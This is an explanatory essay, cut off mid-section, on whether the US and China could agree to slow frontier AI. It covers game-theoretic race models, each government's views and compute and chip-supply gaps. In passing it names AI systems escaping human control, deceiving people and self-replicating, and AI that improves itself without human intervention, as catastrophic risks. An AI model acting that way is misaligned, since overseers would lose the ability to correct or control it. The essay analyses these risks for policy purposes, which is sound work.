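# Whether the United States and China can agree to slow frontier AI, and what narrower agreements can deliver

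## Two kinds of agreement and where the two countries stand

The United States and China are home to the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their governments compete over the technology, and both have reason to fear it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting in September 2026. The two countries could respond by agreeing to slow down, but no such agreement exists. Why might they still fail to slow AI, and what could they agree on instead?

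The journalist Derek Thompson often hears the same argument in conversations about AI safety. As he summarizes it in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not. Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists because so many people who defended American strategy in these terms also admitted that they were not experts on China.

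The argument depends mainly on two steps. The first, that America cannot slow down alone, is a claim about incentives and about how long a country in the lead could safely pause. The second, that China will not slow down, sounds like a claim about Chinese intentions, though people who make it may mean something else, such as that nobody could check whether China had slowed down.

### The basic terms

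A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes with every major release, and there is no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to other models, potential for severe harm, or the amount of computing used in training, along with the view that the term is hype. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose writing group came from Chinese institutions, defines the term by capability and sets no fixed computing threshold. The choice of definition matters in drafting a treaty. A computing threshold gives inspectors a number to check, while a capability definition follows the danger more closely but lets the parties argue about which models it covers.

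*Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two leading AI powers, divides compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The same chips can do all three, so a company that stops capability research still has its chips and could use them for that research again later.

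A model's *weights* are the numerical parameters that hold what it learned in training. When a developer publishes *open weights*, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. With *hosted access*, users send requests to servers that the developer or a licensed provider controls, and they never receive the weights. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compared a closed model to going to a restaurant and an open model to getting the recipe.

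A rival who downloads a model's weights can use and copy the model at once, but learns less about how to build the next one than they would from the training data and code, which developers mostly keep to themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

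Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, points out. Users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a hosted service, and they can run the model where no one is monitoring it.

One of the safeguards at stake is the *classifier*, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. If someone asks a hosted model how to make a virus more contagious, the classifier can stop the request before it reaches the main model, or hold back the reply. A company that hosts its model can run a classifier for every user, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without one.

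### What each agreement would limit

A *slowdown agreement* limits how fast the parties make models more capable; a pause sets that limit at zero. A *misuse agreement* limits who can use dangerous capabilities, but not how capable the parties can make their models.

| | Slowdown agreement | Misuse agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The pace at which models become more capable | Who can use dangerous capabilities |
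| A typical rule | A cap on the compute that goes into training a model | Dangerous capabilities stay behind hosted access and classifiers |
| Who must comply | Every developer near the frontier, including government projects | Developers, cloud providers and websites that distribute models |
| What breaking it looks like | Continued development in secret | Publishing dangerous weights, or running a hosted service without its safeguards |
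| What stays legal | Using existing models; safety research | Training stronger models |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement that caps training compute, with China and the NATO countries as signatories. The cap would slow progress without pausing it, because better training data and algorithms would continue to improve models. Finke expects the parties to raise the limit in steps as conditions allow.

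The monitoring also need not fall equally on both countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a fictional scenario, set at a date that has now passed, in which an American system can do almost all remote work, the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two countries reach a deal under which the monitoring falls mostly on the United States. The scenario illustrates why an agreement might require monitoring the United States as well as China.

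The most threatening breach of a slowdown agreement is a *secret advance*, in which a party that has promised to stop developing more capable AI secretly continues. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists covert state-backed projects inside member countries and countries that never joined among the ways the deal could fail. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human abilities. A leader who suspected a covert project in another member country would have to weigh the danger of letting it continue against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence at home.

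A misuse agreement applies to a different group, the companies that host and distribute models. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, the United States would require cloud providers, and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face where programmers download code and models, to ensure that foreign open models had passed American safety certification before hosting them. China might adopt a similar regime or rely on the American one. Developers could still train whatever they wished under this proposal.

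Such a deal would be aimed mainly at criminals, terrorists and other outsiders, because the two governments want to keep some dangerous uses of AI for themselves. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* gives the examples of finding unknown software flaws to attack and using AI's persuasiveness to recruit spies. Washington and Beijing fear these abilities in others' hands, but neither is likely to give up its own.

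The two kinds of agreement also address different dangers. The World Internet Conference lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception by AI, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities as catastrophic risks. A misuse agreement addresses the spread of capabilities but does very little about a model that escapes control inside the company that built it, which is the danger at the start of the argument Thompson keeps hearing. A slowdown agreement gives more time to prevent loss of control, but it doesn't make existing models less dangerous or remove weights that are already public.

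The danger a government finds more pressing may shape which agreement it will consider. The World Internet Conference lists misuse among the most pressing present concerns and says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are insufficiently understood. This is the view of its writing group and doesn't commit any government, but it comes from people close to Chinese policy and industry.

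### Who leads and who follows

American companies make the most capable AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest of any publicly available model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", though Google's Gemini models are also at or near the frontier. All three companies provide their strongest models only through hosted access.

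The main Chinese followers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists all four among the developers that publish weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the same index in December, ahead of the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, at 323. Raschka puts Kimi about three months behind the public frontier, though the leading companies may have reached Kimi's level earlier with unreleased models. The followers also work with much less compute, partly because of the US government's *export controls*, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad.

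What each country would give up depends on the kind of agreement. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would change how Chinese laboratories do business now more than it would for the leading American companies, which already withhold their weights. A slowdown would take away something the American companies value more, the chance to extend their lead.

Analysts disagree about whether the two countries are trying to build the same thing. American laboratories often talk about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Kyle Chan of Brookings describes as AI that can do basically any cognitive task a human can. Chan thinks China is more focused on using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Some of Thompson's sources are less sure. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who admits his view is an outlier, noted that DeepSeek and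 Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to it. But companies' ambitions are weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership wants.

AI already does a growing share of AI research, so a lead in models can become a lead in the speed of making better ones. Gan's model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes that by the end the same compute yields research ten times as fast. The tenfold figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured it. But if the effect is anywhere near that large, a few months' head start or a few months of cheating could be worth much more to either country late in the race than it is now.

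### Three meanings of "unachievable"

People who say a slowdown agreement between the United States and China is unachievable may be making any of three claims, and they do not always notice which one.

One possibility is that no stable agreement exists even in theory. An agreement is stable if neither side gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise alone won't hold. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that this dynamic is real, but doubted that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), prefer the stag hunt as a model. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. They hunt the stag if they trust each other and chase hares if they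 don't, and in both cases neither gains by switching alone, so cooperation and rivalry are both stable. Whether a stable agreement is possible in theory therefore depends on which game the two countries are playing, and that depends on what each believes it would win or lose.

A different claim is that a stable agreement is possible in principle but *verification* is out of reach, meaning that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word. Someone who thinks this can still accept that both countries would be better off slowing down together. In Gan's account, cooperation can last as long as each country gains at least as much from it as it must spend on enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. "We cannot verify it" may then only mean that verification is too expensive at present, in which case cheaper methods would make it feasible.

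The remaining claim is that the two governments may never sign an agreement, even if its terms would hold and inspectors could check them. Suspicion alone might be enough to prevent it. When the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Yet later that month the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The political obstacle could change faster than the other two, since a serious accident or a new president might strengthen or weaken it.

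The claims need different evidence, because even a perfect inspection system would not refute the claim that each country prefers to race whatever the other does, and a friendly summit would not show whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. The next sections cover the evidence on each claim in turn, and then how far the same obstacles hinder a misuse agreement.

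## Why each government may prefer to keep going

A slowdown agreement can be stable only if neither government expects to gain by breaking it. Nobody can observe those expectations directly, but Gan illustrates them with a numerical example in which each country either pauses or advances its capability research. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. Gan calls the two countries only the leader and the follower, and gives both the same values.

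| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If China advances, the United States gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing yields more in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and China faces the same choice. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

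This is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to a story RAND researchers devised in the 1950s about two captured criminals who can each betray the other or stay silent. A promise to pause doesn't change the payoffs, so each country would still gain 0.7 by breaking the promise while the other kept it. Monitoring could remove that gain by giving the other country time to restart, but this basic version of the game has no monitoring.

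Gan calculates each of the four payoffs by multiplying a country's chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of what it would then have, and subtracting the cost of its choice, which is 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control, the power that would come with the most advanced AI, is worth another 4 to a country that has all of it. If both countries pause or both advance, each expects half of that control. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

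| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances alone | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last row explains much of the pressure to keep going. A country that waits still faces the 20% risk its rival creates, and it gets no share of control if things go well.

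Both governments could keep going even if neither wants to dominate. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma. As Gan summarizes it, a country's effort to protect its own position can provoke a response that leaves both countries worse off. Beijing may see an American data centre built as insurance against China as a bid for control, and Washington may see a Chinese one the same way.

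### How much danger it takes to change the game

Gan chose the inputs as illustrations and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The thresholds below show how far these values can change before the prisoner's dilemma disappears. They come from putting other values into Gan's formulas and are not Gan's own results.

Gan puts the risk that a country racing alone causes a catastrophe at 20%. The payoff from advancing alone is 5 × (1 − risk) − 0.8. If the risk exceeds 34%, this falls below 2.5, the payoff from pausing when the rival has also paused, so a country does better to pause if its rival does. But if the rival advances, racing still yields 1.0, compared with less than 0.5 for waiting. Each country then does best by matching the other, which makes the game a stag hunt.

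A stag hunt still requires a lot of trust. If the lone racer's risk is 40%, the same as Gan assumes for a mutual race, advancing alone yields 2.2 and waiting while the rival advances yields 0.4. A government should then pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause. Otherwise it does better to race, even though it would prefer that both stop.

At still higher risks, the pressure to race disappears. If the risk exceeds 70% and is the same whether one country advances or both do, a country does better to stay out even when its rival is racing. The half of the control it would gain by joining is then so unlikely to benefit anyone that it doesn't justify the extra cost of development.

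The value of control matters as much as the risk. If Gan's original risks are kept but control is worth less than 2 instead of 4, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Gan also values survival at only a quarter of control, which is strange for a government that takes extinction seriously. If survival were worth 10 instead of 1, advancing against a paused rival would become worse than pausing once the risk passed about 19%, just below the figure Gan uses.

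*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mainly varies how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning safely, and allows the harm to be many times larger than the benefit. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses has no chance of causing one, and although pausing slows it down, it can still win. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence.

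The model has four "worlds". In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing any assurance. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Which world applies depends on the gap between the countries, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

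Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe would have to be to change each government's choice. Suppose two equally capable countries are in a winner-takes-all race where capability matters much more than luck. If both governments think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. Many people would put the figure far above 8.9 for an outcome that may include human extinction, but governments might not.

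Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who favour racing and reach a similar position. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about surviving, then a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes accumulating existential risks.

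Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe a stag hunt, but they argue for it differently, starting from the fact that one country's use of an AI model doesn't prevent another from using it. The "stag" that the two countries could catch together is avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as an escalating crisis, along with the commercial gains from developing AI for the public's benefit. Washington and Beijing could have all of that while training ever more capable models, so this version offers less support for a slowdown than the term "stag hunt" suggests. It's a good argument for crisis hotlines and trade, but it doesn't establish whether either government would stop training more capable models.

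### The argument for getting there first

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that more danger does not favour restraint, at least once a race is under way, whereas the calculations so far suggest that it does.

In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally, whoever causes it. A player deciding whether to move first compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. The harm from a catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out. A worse potential catastrophe makes deployment less valuable for both players but gives neither a reason to wait longer. Tan calls the conditions under which both players still rush to deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets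 worse.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, illustrates this with a product that has a 50% chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market. But if the prize is control of the world, and the explosion would kill the loser along with the winner, each side may prefer the gamble to certain defeat. The essay contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where neither superpower could hope to gain by striking first.

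Gan's formulas contain a version of the same cancellation. If a second racer adds nothing to the risk, the value of survival, however large, drops out of the choice between racing and waiting. The government then weighs only half the value of control, discounted for the risk, against the extra cost of development. It could value survival enormously and still race if it believed that its rival was certain to build the dangerous system and that its own project would add no further risk.

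So the argument depends on those two beliefs. If a second project would add to the danger, survival is a reason to stay out. In Gan's example, a second project raises the risk from 20% to 40%. And if the rival might stop, racing should be compared with a mutual pause, where the risk is much lower. Tan uses this second point to explain the more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. As Tan summarizes it, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Their players choose whether to start racing, whereas Tan's already assume that the rival will accelerate.

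Many people hope that a disaster short of extinction, a "warning shot", would lead governments to negotiate. Tan expects it to fail, because the winner would still take everything. In Gan's game it could succeed by raising both governments' estimates of the risk above 34%. I would not treat either result as a forecast. They differ because they make different assumptions about whether each government would still believe, after the disaster, that the other could stop.

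In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute both the first belief and the size of the prize. They reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind, but argue that governments should not accept this ranking. Racing increases several largely unrelated dangers. An AI system might escape control, someone might use an obedient one to seize power, or a country that feared losing might start a war to stop its rival. Showing that one is unlikely does little to rule out the others. Winning also might not bring domination, and if it doesn't, losing is much less frightening because the loser can catch up.

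They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does, because announcing a race gives the rival a reason to join.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fairly present the arguments for racing that don't depend on fear of China. Safe AI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and a slowdown would delay those benefits. Safety researchers may also need more capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown could hold back some of the safety work it was meant to allow. If these arguments are right, Gan's figure of 0.2 for the cost of pausing may be too low.

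### Whether a close race is a reason to stop

The gap between the two countries also affects the incentives, though researchers disagree about the direction. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of these models, has teams that differ in ability and can gain speed by cutting safety precautions. The team with the highest ability minus precautions builds the first powerful AI, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster. Each team also has some degree of enmity, which is how much it minds another team's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

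Suppose that two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and that ability and precautions can affect the score by the same amount. At full enmity, each team takes half of the possible precautions, and disaster follows half the time. If enmity is halved, both teams take every precaution. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that left several companies racing inside each country would therefore solve only part of the problem.

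When the teams know each other's abilities, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about rivals could be dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalized the model and found that information can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. The danger outweighs the benefit mainly in what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisive races, where a small lead makes victory very likely.

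Their historical cases show how this can go wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its rivals. The four cases fit the model, but they cannot test it because they were chosen to illustrate it.

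Anyone can see the gap of about three months between the two countries' published AI models, but their unreleased models are harder to compare. Each government therefore knows that the race is fairly close but not how close, and could make the kind of mistake the Air Force made.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a close contest gives both countries a reason to cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a lead of nine and a half miles might reasonably run. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, because each has a serious chance of dying. They wrote this after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones, which many people in Washington took as a reason to race harder.

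In the footrace, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the runners can jointly cancel the race and be sure that it stays cancelled. If either could start running again while the other was walking home, the problem would return. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American-Chinese laboratory at the frontier to deal with this, but they acknowledge that each country would still worry about a secret project elsewhere.

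The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask how carefully countries behave while they race, and Goldstein and Salib ask whether they would rather not race at all. Roussel and colleagues associate closely matched countries with Preemption, the world in which both race. Yet in their formulas, the fear of catastrophe needed for both countries to pause is lowest when they are exactly level, which is the case that gave the figure of 1.6. If the leader would instead win four times out of five, the follower keeps racing against a paused leader unless it thinks catastrophe would be more than about 3.1 times as bad as winning would be good. The leader needs hardly any fear to pause, because it has a good chance of winning safely, while the follower has to take risks to win at all.

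This result suggests that a larger American lead may not make an agreement easier, because it may make Washington more willing to stop but Beijing less willing. The effect probably depends on how hostile the countries are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

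### How Washington and Beijing see the stakes

Each government's choice depends on the payoffs it perceives, and officials in Washington describe AI as a race with a winner. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. A year earlier, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, a congressional commission on China had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist who told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma was real, also told him that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and make the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan added that nuclear security specialists find this hard to accept.

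American policy has not always matched the claim that coming second in AI would mean subjugation. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China, with a 25% fee on the sales. A government convinced of that claim would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up. Either the administration does not fully believe the claim, or it has other goals that sometimes matter more.

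Beijing's view is harder to establish. Sheehan thinks China's leaders care far more about AI than about any other technology, but see it as something to add to other industries. Their main policy is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. He says they do not share the American tendency to judge every new result by whether it brings AGI closer.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, called the idea that China would race ahead if America slowed down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He said that only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American outlook, and that Chinese companies spend $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI while American companies spend more than $1 trillion. He also noted that Chinese authorities have checked 700 or 800 models before allowing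 their release.

Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending may reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of ambition. The regulation concerns what companies release, and a government can inspect every chatbot for safety and propaganda while still wanting the most capable models it can get. Graylin himself said that the regulation hadn't slowed companies down much.

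The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, gives a similar picture to Graylin's. The host concluded from Tse's account that Chinese researchers care less about AGI timelines and self-improving AI than about useful applications. He also asked why China had refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips when Washington allowed their sale, if it was in an all-out race. The question is fair, but a government planning for a long contest might refuse foreign chips to help its own chipmakers grow.

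More recent evidence points the other way. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Martin Chorzempa, whose dissenting view of Chinese companies' ambitions Thompson also recorded, said that some of these companies discuss self-improving AI on earnings calls. He described them as fast followers that expect to use American laboratories' solutions to the hard problems of alignment and security. If he is right, the companies may underestimate the risks of their own work.

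The two countries may also expect different kinds of progress. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. Someone who expects slow progress has less reason to think that whoever builds AGI first will control everything.

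Such a difference could make Washington the obstacle to an agreement, contrary to the usual argument. Under Gan's figures for risks and costs, a Chinese government that valued control at less than 2 would do better to pause whatever the United States did, while an American government that valued control at 4 would still gain by advancing if China paused. The evidence on Beijing's views is too thin to establish this, but it is enough to show that "China won't slow down" is a guess.

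Governments may also be changing how they see the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that they have become more worried about losing control of AI, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that countries began founding in November 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and President Trump later revoked one item cited, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Public worry also matters only if it influences the people who make the decisions.

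### From the game to real governments

Gan's game shows that promises alone will not hold if both governments rank the outcomes as Gan does and neither can check on the other in time. It can't show that the governments rank them that way. Modest changes to the game's inputs, which no one has measured, produce a stag hunt or a game in which both countries pause without an agreement.

The game also treats each country as one decision-maker that chooses once. In practice, an American president has to think about elections, and companies in both countries compete with one another for customers and staff. A government might want a pause but lack the authority to impose one, or agree to a pause that its successor abandons. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly. Gan notes that repeatedly renewing an agreement could make cooperation easier, since a country that cheats today gives up the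 benefits of later rounds, but this helps less if the first country to cheat successfully wins permanently.

A country could also choose something between stopping and racing, such as continuing more slowly and spending more on safety. Roussel and colleagues suspect that this would be the best choice in some narrow circumstances. A cap on training compute is an agreement of this sort. If the parties can still make progress openly, they have less to gain from cheating on a cap than on a full pause, but a cap also removes less of the danger.

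Finally, equal payoffs are a poor fit for two countries with very unequal amounts of compute. Suppose the United States could expect 60% of the control in either a contested race or a mutual pause. China's payoff from pausing together would fall from 2.5 to about 2.1, while its payoff from a successful secret advance would stay at 3.2. China, which has fewer chips, would therefore have the stronger reason to cheat.

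## How scarce chips shape the bargain

China has much less compute than the United States, but estimates of the US lead range from about 6:1 to about 25:1 because they count different things.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by the research group Epoch AI that compares production by the leading chip designer in each country. The study measures computing power against the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s.

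But Nvidia sells to the whole world, Huawei has Chinese competitors, and Chinese companies use many foreign chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, instead compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and puts the gap at roughly six or seven to one. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's figure comes from Chinese firms' use of American chips. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

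The gap between the two countries' largest data centres is wider than the national gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

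### What China cannot make

Lithography machines print an AI chip's circuit pattern on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones, and export controls keep them out of China. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's new processors, has to print patterns in repeated passes on older machines. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

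China's tightest shortage in 2026 is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply it to Nvidia, while China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce it in volume. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on this memory took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total will use a slower type of memory, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

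Memory is scarce outside China too. Nvidia is the largest buyer, but because of the cost and the shortage, it plans to put less memory in next year's flagship chip than it had intended.

China is better placed in packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and export controls don't cover many of the tools they need. Huawei hopes to exploit this by stacking layers of processor circuits, but its first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030.

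*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that electricity is China's main advantage. The gap in buildings and power is also much smaller than the gap in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 and China more than 24, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. If China could buy as many chips as it wanted, it could probably put them to use quickly. Access to chips is therefore a valuable concession for Washington to offer, but also a dangerous one to make.

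The United States shares control of the chip supply with the Netherlands, which makes the chipmaking machines, Taiwan, which has the best factories, and South Korea, which makes most of the memory. Any promise to tighten or lift export controls therefore depends partly on governments that would not be in the negotiations.

### Three rules for a ten-to-one gap

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, a round ratio within the range of the estimates. The two governments agree that compute should grow more slowly and have to choose a rule.

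| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current levels | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | China |
| Equal ceilings of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | United States |
| Equal ceilings of 100 | 100 | 10, rising to 100 | 10 to 1, falling to 1 to 1 | United States |
| Equal cuts of 50% | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 | China, and the United States if it suspects hidden chips |

A freeze would let both countries keep the chips they have but stop them from adding more. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the United States would go from 100 units to 330 in a year and China from 10 to 33, so the United States would forgo ten times as much growth under a freeze. But it would also keep its lead, while China would be promising to stay at a tenth of the American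 level. China would accept that only if it expected to do worse without the agreement.

Equal ceilings always restrict the United States first, although they sound fairer. By accepting one, Washington would be agreeing to let China catch up. A ceiling of 10 would make the United States switch off nine in ten of its chips and China none. A ceiling of 100 would stop American growth at once, but China could keep growing at the world's average rate for almost two years before reaching it. A ceiling of 200 would restrict the United States after seven months and China after two and a half years.

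Equal percentage cuts leave the ratio between the two countries unchanged, so Beijing has the same objection to them as to a freeze. Its other objection is that China's hospitals, factories and armed forces are more than a tenth the size of America's, and a 50% cut would leave them only 5 units to share.

Washington might object as well, because hidden chips matter more as the declared stocks shrink. Suppose China secretly has 3 units on top of the 10 it declares. Under a freeze, the true ratio of American to Chinese chips is 100 to 13, or 7.7 to 1. If both countries halve their declared stocks, it becomes 50 to 8, or about 6 to 1. If both cut by 90%, it becomes 10 to 4, or 2.5 to 1. Washington therefore has to be more confident that it has found all of China's chips before it agrees to a deeper cut.

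The governments could avoid some of these objections by capping training compute instead of the total stock of chips. An equal cap, the kind of limit Finke assumes, could be set at a level both countries can reach, which would give Beijing formal equality and let American companies keep their chips. But those companies could still serve ten times as many customers and run ten times as many experiments, some of which would reveal ways to train a better model with the same compute. The cap would be easier to sign than equal ceilings on chips, but it would slow AI less.

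The two countries could also agree to unequal ceilings. The United States might stop at 100 while China grew to 30. Neither government would like this much, but each might prefer it to an unlimited race. The ceilings they chose would depend on what each expected to happen without a deal.

### Spare chips and the value of waiting

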